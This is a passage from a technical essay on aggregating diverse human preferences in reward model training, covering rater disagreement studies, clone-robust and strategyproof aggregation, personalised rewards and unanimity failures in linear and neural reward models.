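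Because a worst-off rule ignores group size, it can also give small, extreme groups great influence over the policy. In the earlier example of answers insulting a rival religion, suppose we describe the 1% who want the insult as losing 200 units whenever it is missing. They are then so badly off without it that the rule requires the policy to insult the rival religion 99.5% of the time, and the result would be the same if they were one in a million. A developer who uses the rule therefore has to decide which groups qualify and which of their preferences to count, and neither decision can be made from the labels alone.

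### An experiment with 1,095 human raters

Experiments with simulated groups show that ordinary training can neglect a minority, but they don't measure how much real groups differ. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

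All the prompts concerned gender. An open model without safety training wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. On each quality, raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the responses, though this includes cases where the scores differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The paper's main findings are that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, and the corresponding differences in ratings are smaller. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. If half of White participants called a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. A similar comparison gives 50% for liberals and 56% for conservatives.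 Ali and colleagues found no clear difference between the two countries on any of the five qualities.

They then fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. A higher-rated response was the winner and a lower-rated one the loser. GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and yes or no for emotional awareness.

To test how the choice of raters affects a model, they compared two groups at a time, training models on the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

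Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to determine what counted as emotionally aware, and compared its judgements with those of two human experts on only 50 responses, finding 85% agreement. The results therefore don't show that some groups give better feedback. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned something that those participants value but GPT-4o-mini's judgements don't capture. Showing each group the finished models and asking which it preferred would have been a more useful test.

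### Effects of combining the same ratings differently

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the same pool of raters and varied how they handled disagreement about toxicity, so differences in the results come from aggregation and data selection rather than from who the raters were.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels per response | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep every rating | about 3 | 0.242 |
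| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 1 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating, ties broken at random | 1 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 1, for roughly 15% of responses | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's, so in this study the aggregation rule mattered more than the raters' gender.

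Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that treating it as noise weakens training. Keeping every rating may work better partly because it provides about three times as many labels, and they don't report giving each method a training set of equal size. Averaging leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, yet works almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. But averaging also erases the disagreement, because a response rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as one rated 3 twice. The result therefore supports using every rater's opinion more than it supports preserving their disagreement.

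Majority voting barely beat using one person's rating, probably because three raters choosing among five categories often have no majority. If they choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", a random tie-break could select any of the three, whereas averaging gives "neutral".

The number of points on the scale had a smaller effect. Converting the ratings to three points gave a reduction of 0.225, and converting them to two gave 0.198. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped every neutral rating.

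Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to their average. When trained on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO trained on the toxicity ratings alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the emotional awareness ratings made the reduction about a third smaller. This experiment combined two criteria rather than the preferences of two groups of people. The criteria sometimes conflict, since participants judged 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

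### How much group membership explains

Other studies of real annotators also find that pooling can leave groups out. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences about model behaviour are subjective and depend on context. They also cite a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups and pass that bias on to models trained on the labels. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), Fleisig and colleagues reported in 2023 that models can predict the majority's judgments well while systematically mispredicting those of minority annotators.

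People in the same demographic group also disagree with each other, so training a separate reward model for each group would not remove all the disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups and found that Krippendorff's α ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. A rater's politics, gender or ethnicity leaves most of this disagreement unexplained.

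In a 2024 survey cited by Chua and colleagues, 49% of young Malaysians supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Separate reward models for these groups would represent their majorities better than a pooled model would. Each group's majority would still outvote the rest of the group, which was more than a quarter of the Malay respondents and about a third of the East Malaysians.

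### Several reward models that vote like the annotators

The disagreement can also be modelled without sorting people into groups. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a different work from their survey, propose training a small set of reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers to a prompt,

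total weight of the reward models that score A above B = share of annotators who prefer A to B

The error is the squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the weighted share of reward models that rank it first, averaged over pairs. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, a single reward model can only rank A first or B first. Ranking A first counts as 100% support, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Three equally weighted models that split two to one in favor of A have an error of about 0.001.

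Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. For an average error of ε, a constant multiple of 1/ε models is enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in the worst case, so they build an approximate set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the observed vote shares and each later model on what the earlier ones fail to explain, adjusting all the weights after each addition.

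The tests used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and a dataset with simulated annotators, with reward models based on Llama-3-8B. On held-out prompts, two to four models usually had a lower error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models also ranked new answers differently. Agreement between pairs of MultiPref models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Some of that variation could be noise, since a badly trained model would also disagree with the others.

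This comparison scores the single model only on which answer it ranks higher, so predicting 70% counts the same as predicting 100%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels could predict the split exactly, as it did for the business plan in the opening example. Halpern and colleagues chose this scoring because they expect fine-tuning to follow the ranking. That is reasonable under strong optimisation, which a later section covers, but the experiment doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than one well-fitted model does. Halpern and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any policies on their reward models.

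A calibrated set could include a reward model with views that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, which would help with the extreme groups that a worst-off rule empowers. The guarantee is weak when opinion is very divided, though. A model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators at least twice as often as the best possible model does. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators choose the more popular answer, so the best possible model disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree at least 74% of the time. No model could meet that threshold, because even one that always sided with the minority would disagree only 63% of the time.

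Matching the split on each pair also doesn't identify the groups of annotators behind it. Suppose half of annotators prefer the short answer about the necklace, and half prefer a direct recommendation about quitting a job. Two reward models could match both splits whether or not the same people hold both preferences. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to find some set of coherent viewpoints that fits the votes.

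The benefit to users depends on how the developer deploys the resulting policies. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing answers from several policies, letting users choose one, or picking one at random according to the weights. In the college example, 20% of students would hear about the grant under random choice, whether or not they needed it. That is no better than the Bradley–Terry policy at β = 1. Showing both answers, or asking students which kind of advice they want, would help the minority much more.

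### A reward model for each person

Gârbacea goes further and argues that assistants should learn each user's preferences. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on their pooled preferences will suit the 60%, while a personalised one can suit each person. She reports gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and none lose.

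That is plausible for length or technical detail, but less so when an answer affects other people, as with the insults to a rival religion, or when users' past choices are a poor guide to what they need. For example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't have shown an interest in it. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalised assistants could create filter bubbles, lock in people's existing values and make psychological manipulation easier, and proposes allowing variation only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk of echo chambers as one reason for keeping their sets of reward models small, so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of each getting a model fitted to their own.

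Training a full reward model for every user would be too expensive, and most users provide few labels. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a cheaper method in which everyone shares a small number K of basic reward functions and person n has a score of

r_n(y) = w₁V₁(y) + w₂V₂(y) + … + w_K V_K(y)

The functions V are learned once from many people's labels, and only the weights w differ between people. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. The method avoids assigning anyone to a demographic group, but it will still serve people poorly if their preferences don't fit any mixture of the shared functions.

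Even with personal reward models, preferences must still be combined when many people share one answer, such as a moderation decision for an online community. For these cases, Freedman has a jury of personal reward models rank several candidate answers, then applies an explicit voting rule that people can inspect and change. In a test with simulated annotators, the choice of jury and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings. Freedman chose it because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, and adding a near-duplicate doesn't change the result under this rule.

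## Duplicate answers and tactical labels that change the winner

Bradley–Terry training lacks the protection against near-duplicates that led Freedman to choose instant-runoff voting. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A gets the higher score. The developer then adds B2, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which every annotator ranks just below B. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the win probabilities are:

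| | Against A | Against B | Against B2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Answer B2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The fitted scores follow the Borda ranking, so B now comes first, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. B gains a full win against its inferior copy, while A gains only 0.6 of a win against it. Before the developer added the copy, A led B by 0.41 points. Now B leads by 0.31, and the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B.

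Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a candidate that every voter ranks next to an existing one can't change the result in this way. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987, and the Borda count fails it.

### Why the result depends on how answers are sampled

Halpern and colleagues argue in their survey that near-copies are especially likely when a language model writes the candidate answers. A model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, so several samples for one prompt often contain the same advice reworded, reordered or at a different length. The number of versions of each answer then reflects the sampling and filtering as much as what annotators want. The argument is based on how models generate text rather than on measurements of real training data.

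Borda scores change when the developer samples candidate answers differently. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three answers, and later tests the same preferences on descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. 40% of annotators rank romance first, then art, then food; 30% rank food first, then romance, then art; and 30% rank art first, then food, then romance. Annotators sometimes choose the answer they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The totals below include half a win for each answer against itself.

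| Focus of the answer | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Total | Total after copying food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Romance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Art | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Food | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copied food answer is identical to the original, so each wins half the comparisons between them. Adding the copy still moves art ahead of romance, because art does better than romance against food and more of the comparisons are now against food. If romance and art answers are equally common among the candidates, art comes first whenever food answers make up more than about 42% of the total. A developer could pass that threshold just by switching to a model that writes about restaurants more often.

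These preferences form a majority cycle, but the reversal can also happen without one. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to both B and C, but adding a copy of C still moves B into first place.

### Weighting answers by the space they represent

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but two sampled answers rarely match word for word. Procaccia and colleagues instead reduce the influence of answers that resemble many others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers, using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. An answer's weight w is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss on each preference pair becomes

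−w(winner) × w(loser) × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

with a similarly weighted penalty on large scores. The fitted scores then rank answers by their weighted average win probability. If the romance, art and food answers each represent a third of the space, copying the food answer leaves the two versions with a sixth each. Romance then leads art by 0.53 to 0.50 both before and after the copying.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance, however small, a new answer that is close enough to an existing one gets nearly the same score and changes no existing score by more than the tolerance. The proof assumes that the data give the true win probability for every pair. It also assumes that each annotator's opinion changes gradually across the space of answers, so near-copies beat each other about half the time.

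The misspelled copy breaks the second assumption, because a tiny change in the text produces a unanimous preference. Suppose A has half the weight, and B and B2 share the rest equally. B still wins, by 0.575 to 0.55. A wins only if B gets more than 60% of the weight it shares with B2, and the method doesn't control how nearby answers divide their weight. In one illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, where answers are points in a square, a new point gets 94% of the weight it shares with the old point beside it.

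Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and reference space, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as close. An embedding might put two answers about college costs close together even though only one mentions the Pell Grant. The method would then treat them as near-copies, even though that difference matters most to some students. An answer unlike all the others also gets a large weight, whether it is original or incoherent.

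To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play the three groups of annotators. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, the focus of each description was chosen at random from romance, art and food. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth option, which raised the expected share of answers about eating from a third to a half. An ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as expected from the table. With the weights, the average scores were roughly the same on both datasets.

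The demonstration is clear, but it uses one prompt and preferences chosen to produce the effect. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not separate so sharply by topic, and that their test doesn't show how common the problem is. They also estimated the weights from random points in a space with up to 1,500 dimensions, and many of those points may not correspond to any sensible answer. Results were similar when they used only points nearer the observed answers. They did not fine-tune a policy on either reward model.

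### Lowering a rival by praising a worse answer

Annotators can cause the same kind of reversal by labelling tactically, without anyone adding an answer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone labels honestly, A's win probabilities against the other two answers add up to 1.6, B's to 1.4 and C's to zero. If B's supporters instead choose C whenever they see it beside A, A's total falls to 1.2, B's stays at 1.4, and B wins.

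B's supporters can change the winner if just over half of them misreport only one of the three comparisons. They need to know that A is B's main rival and that C is too weak to win. The tactic can also backfire. If the two camps are the same size and A's supporters respond by choosing C over B, all three answers tie, even though everybody considers C the worst.

The labels are now identical to those in the B2 example, with C in place of B2. In that example, 40% of annotators honestly preferred B2 to A, and here 40% pretend to prefer C to A. A developer who sees only the labels cannot tell these cases apart, so any correction based on the labels alone would also suppress an honest minority's preferences.

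Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that the Borda rule gives annotators this kind of incentive, but switching to another voting rule would not fully remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. If three or more candidates can win, either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise or how much a voter would have to know to exploit them.

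Rules can still differ in how easy they are to exploit. Majority voting on labels would have kept A in first place in both the copying and the tactical example, because A beats each rival by 60 to 40 and the other 40% can't change that. It doesn't offer this protection when no answer beats all the others.

### How much one annotator can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who choose their labels to influence the finished policy. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One of the methods it examines estimates each annotator's weights separately, then optimises a cautious estimate of total welfare.

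In one of their examples, two annotators each care about only one quality, say brevity for the first and politeness for the second. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no politeness. With honest labels, A wins with a total utility of 1 against B's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator's actual utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

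The same lie can defeat the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains the policy for the worst-off group. An annotator who exaggerates how bad an answer is for them appears worst off, so the policy changes to suit them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with much greater damage, in which one dishonest annotator reduces welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of what was possible. The annotator wants an answer that has a lot of a feature nobody cares about, so they pretend to care about that feature intensely. They only have to keep choosing answers with more of it, because consistent choices look like strong preferences. The other annotators' preferences are so mild that this pretended intensity outweighs them all.

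This result concerns a method that fits each annotator separately and adds the results, so it is sometimes easy to over-read. In pooled Bradley–Terry training, someone who supplies 1% of the labels on each pair can change each win probability by at most one percentage point. If every answer can receive any score, that person can change the order only when two answers are already close. The risk is larger when a few people supply most of the labels, as in Anthropic's early data, or when many people coordinate.

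### What protection costs

A method is strategyproof if labelling honestly is each annotator's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that limit is 2.5%.

The proof turns reward learning into an election, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Suppose the method always follows one of k annotators. That annotator values answer A at 1 and answer B at almost 1, while everyone else values A at almost 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total value of about 1, when B would have given about k. Choosing the winner partly at random doesn't avoid the bound, and neither does collecting more labels. But this is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about the loss with typical annotators.

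To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median across annotators, and trains the policy on a cautious estimate of those medians. Suppose five annotators' weights on brevity are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the last one claims 400 instead of 4, the average rises from 1.8 to 81, but the median stays at 2. Pretending to dislike brevity could only lower the median, which that annotator doesn't want.

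The added assumption is that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others, which is plausible for brevity and politeness but not for brevity and detail. Under this assumption, the upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons they label, so labelling four times as many roughly halves it. But part of the bound on lost welfare grows with the number of annotators. If the team doubles, each person has to label four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

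The median also doesn't depend on how far the minority's preferences are from the majority's. In the college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant raises average utility, but the median student would rather not read about it, so the method would leave it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues' welfare guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in a case like this. A rule that stops people from exaggerating their needs will also tend to give little weight to people whose needs really are exceptional. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments.

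### Making annotators pay for their influence

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules without payments, so adding payments offers a way round it. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) have annotators report probabilities over answers instead of choosing one. They combine the reports in a way meant to maximise total welfare, and charge annotators amounts designed to make honest reporting each one's best choice.

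Many payment rules for fine-tuning build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the brevity example, the honest annotator gets 0.5 and pays nothing, because the other annotator would have chosen answer A anyway. If that annotator lies, they get 0.75 but the other annotator loses 0.5, so the liar pays 0.5 and ends up with 0.25.

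This works if money and preferences about the model are on a common scale. A richer annotator could more easily afford to push the policy their way, so equal payments would not mean equal influence. It is also awkward to charge people for opinions they are hired to give, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to older schemes that pay people for subjective answers nobody can check. Output agreement rewards an annotator for matching someone else's answer. This encourages effort on questions with a shared answer, but when opinion is divided it pays people in the minority to guess what the majority thinks. Bayesian truth serum partly avoids this by also asking people to predict others' answers, then rewarding answers that are more common than predicted. Neither payment would necessarily deter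 misreporting by someone who cares more about changing the model than about the money.

### Whether real annotators label tactically

None of these works offers evidence that paid annotators or users label tactically. The survey for economists names strategic and ideologically motivated labelling as possibilities, alongside inattention, but gives no data on how common they are. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

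Contractors probably have less incentive than chatbot users to label tactically. A contractor who will never use the finished model has little reason to care which answer it gives, and someone who sees one pair at a time may not know which answers are leading. Users who rate a chatbot's answers have more at stake, especially on political questions, and an organised group could agree on a tactic in advance. Ordinary sampling can produce near-copies of an answer even when nobody is trying to influence the result.

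An experiment could measure tactical labelling by telling a random half of annotators that their choices will train an assistant they will use, and the rest that theirs will have no effect. If annotators in the first group more often chose a poor answer over a strong rival to their favourite, that would be evidence of tactics, although the instructions might also make people label more carefully.

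## Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trained reward model can score answer A above answer B even when every annotator prefers B. This violates unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies. The failure arises because a real reward model uses shared parameters to score all answers, whereas near-copies and tactical labels can change the winner even when every answer can receive whatever score fits it best.

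### One set of weights for all answers

The proof concerns a simple reward model. Each answer y has a list of d numbers, its features, which training does not change. The model has one weight per feature and computes

r(y) = w₁x₁(y) + w₂x₂(y) + … + w_d x_d(y)

A developer could build such a model by removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, using the resulting embedding as the features, and training only the weights on those features. Ge and colleagues assume that annotators judge answers by the same features, each with their own weights. Any one annotator's weights would therefore correctly order every pair of answers on which all annotators agree, so the model can represent their unanimous preferences.

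Training chooses the weights that minimise the sum, over all annotators and pairs, of

ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner))

The Bradley–Terry loss is ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). The theorem covers any non-negative loss ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. A loss is convex if each equal step in the wrong direction adds at least as much loss as the step before. For every such loss, there is a set of features and a population of annotators for which the fitted model reverses a unanimous preference. The proof assumes the model is fitted to every annotator's complete ranking, so collecting more labels would not help.

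### An example with six answers

The construction uses three answers and a near-copy of each. Suppose the two features are length and warmth. The first group, 70% of annotators, likes long answers and values one point of warmth as much as 300 words. The other 30% want short answers and don't care about warmth. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's labels gives these scores, with C set to zero:

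| Answer | Words | Warmth | Rank for the 70% | Rank for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 300 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.15 |
| A2 | 290 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.09 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| B2 | 190 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |
| C2 | 90 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.05 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C, the first group because it is slightly warmer and the second because it is ten words shorter. The model scores C2 lower because it has learned a weight of 0.53 per hundred words and only 0.08 per point of warmth, so C2 loses more for being shorter than it gains for being warmer.

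Those weights come mainly from the comparisons among A, B and C. Annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, so without the near-copies, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A is 100 words longer than B and equally warm, while B is 100 words longer than C and one point warmer. The two gaps can be equal only if warmth has no weight. The near-copies mostly repeat these comparisons, so the weight on warmth stays close to zero when they are added.

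The comparison between C and C2 has too little influence to correct this. The two answers are so alike that the loss on this pair stays near log 2, or 0.69, whichever scores higher. For C2 to match C's score, the weight on a point of warmth would have to be twice the weight on a hundred words. That change would lower the loss on this pair by 0.025 and raise the loss on all the others by 0.076.

A score gap of 0.05 is tiny, but the model applies the same weights to answers that nobody has compared. Both groups would prefer a new answer to B if it were 100 words shorter and half a point warmer, yet the model would score it 0.49 points lower than B and predict that only 38% of people prefer it.

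The weights printed for the first group in the original proof don't produce that group's stated ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note the error and say that the proof works with a corrected value. The example above uses a corrected value.

### Why separate scores would prevent it

If each answer could receive any score, Bradley–Terry training would rank the six answers by Borda score, and C2 would finish above C. Every annotator ranks C2 above C, so anyone who prefers C to a third answer also prefers C2 to it. C2 therefore does at least as well as C against every other answer and beats C directly, which gives it the higher Borda score. This argument is valid only if each annotator's rankings are consistent and all pairs are compared equally often.

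The example also violates what Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the fitted model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. Here the first group's ranking agrees with every majority, and that group's own weights produce it, but the model puts C above C2. Unlike the failure of unanimity, this failure can occur without shared weights, because the Borda ranking can itself disagree with majorities.

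Ge and colleagues prove that label majority voting, which fits the weights to majority labels, satisfies the majority condition for essentially any non-decreasing loss. They also prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority, including this one, can guarantee unanimity. Their proof uses majority preferences that no set of weights can fully reproduce, so any ranking the rule chooses must reverse some majority. Because the rule ignores the sizes of the majorities, it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a unanimous preference, and the majority it reverses may be unanimous. Xiao and colleagues proved, however, that majority voting does respect unanimity when each answer has a separate score.

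### A repair based on Copeland scores

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that enforces unanimity directly. It builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Find every pair on which annotators are unanimous, and rule out any weights that would reverse one of these pairs.
2. Go through the answers in order of Copeland score, and give first place to the first answer that some remaining set of weights can put there.
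3. Fill second place in the same way while keeping first place fixed, and continue to the end.

The resulting ranking satisfies both unanimity and the majority condition. If more than half of annotators rank the same answer first, the rule does too, and moving the winning answer up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

Each check in steps 2 and 3 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers, so ranking 2,000 answers could take about two million checks. Applying the rule also requires knowing which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this by sampling, or by inferring each annotator's full ranking from a few choices. A dataset with one label per comparison is little help in identifying unanimous pairs.

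The rule also creates a problem when the developer fine-tunes a policy, because it determines the order of the answers but not the distances between their scores. The linear program that Ge and colleagues use to turn a ranking into weights separates ranked answers by at least one point, however narrow the majority was. The distances that fine-tuning relies on therefore no longer reflect how annotators voted. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and do not claim that their rule outperforms existing methods.

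### Larger models and more balanced data

Using a more flexible model than a linear one doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of the features, whatever limit the developer sets on its degree. Their result covers Bradley–Terry and other smooth, strictly convex losses.

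In Hollender and Kraiczy's construction, two thirds of annotators care only about getting more of the first feature, x₁, and the rest care only about getting more of the second, x₂. One answer has slightly more of both than another, so everyone prefers it. The other answers are placed so that the best-fitting polynomial is close to −x₁ − x₂. The trained model therefore penalises both features, although nobody dislikes either. The construction needs four answers for a linear reward, eight for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

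Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. Their construction needs 27 answers for a network with two hidden units and about 1.5 million for one with 100, though these are not the smallest numbers at which the failure can occur. A bigger network may fit a given set of comparisons correctly and still fail on a larger set. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of any fixed size.

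Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a comparison, a large score gap in either direction raises the training loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training then prioritizes the differences that are most common in the data or largest in feature terms. In the six-answer example, length differences dominate. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a failure can occur with one annotator and three answers if the developer explicitly limits the size of the weights.

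This explanation led them to try changing the data. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear reward model satisfies unanimity, even for pairs nobody compared, if these differences cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. If the fitted weights got a unanimous preference wrong, rotating them towards that preference would bring them closer to every annotator's own weights and reduce everyone's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

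Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail when the lengths vary, even if the directions are evenly spread. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking embeddings for imbalance, but they don't work out how many comparisons a developer would need or report any experiments.

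The majority condition can still fail with perfectly balanced data, but this may not be a defect. If two groups have different weights, the condition requires the model to adopt the first group's weights entirely when that group's share is 51%, and the second group's entirely when the first group's share is 49%. A developer might reasonably prefer weights in between.

### Choosing the loss to get a voting rule

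An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the usual training procedure and replace the loss. One target is Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest labels. Writing g for the winner's score minus the loser's, their loss for it is

σ(−g/T)

where T sets how smooth the loss is. As T approaches zero, a pair in the right order costs nothing and a pair in the wrong order costs 1, so the total loss counts disagreements. Widening a gap that already has the right sign earns almost nothing, which removes the pressure behind the six-answer failure. In that example, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the first group's, and it puts C2 above C.

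Kemeny's rule does not always prevent these reversals. When shared weights make some rankings impossible, minimizing the loss selects the possible ranking with the fewest disagreements with people's pairwise preferences, and Ge and colleagues show that this ranking can reverse a unanimous preference. A table in *Differential Voting* nevertheless lists the linear version of Kemeny's rule as satisfying unanimity.

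The second loss is meant to reproduce the Copeland ranking:

−tanh(k(σ(g/T) − ½)) + (λ/2)g²

The constant k controls how quickly the first term levels off, and λ keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair this loss favours the majority's choice. Their proof for several answers, however, uses the wins implied by the model's own scores, not annotator majorities. When k is large and λ negligible, the loss approaches −1 for a correctly ordered pair and +1 for a wrongly ordered one. Minimising it then also minimises the number of disagreements, so the second loss also amounts to Kemeny's rule.

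In tests on simulated preferences over five, seven and nine answers, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first when the labels came from a mixture of hidden contexts, whereas the Kemeny loss always ranked it first. But each answer's score could vary independently in these tests, so they don't show how the losses behave when the scores depend on shared weights.

### Measuring how far a linear reward falls short

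Nasipuri and colleagues start from the possibility that no set of weights satisfies the conditions. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can put the middle answer second but never first or last. Their method adds a separate correction, or slack, to each answer's score:

r(y) = w₁x₁(y) + … + w_d x_d(y) + slack(y)

A single linear program minimises the total slack needed for every unanimous and majority preference to hold by a chosen margin η. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous one. The program always has a solution, whereas Ge and colleagues' rule returns nothing if no weights can satisfy every unanimous preference.

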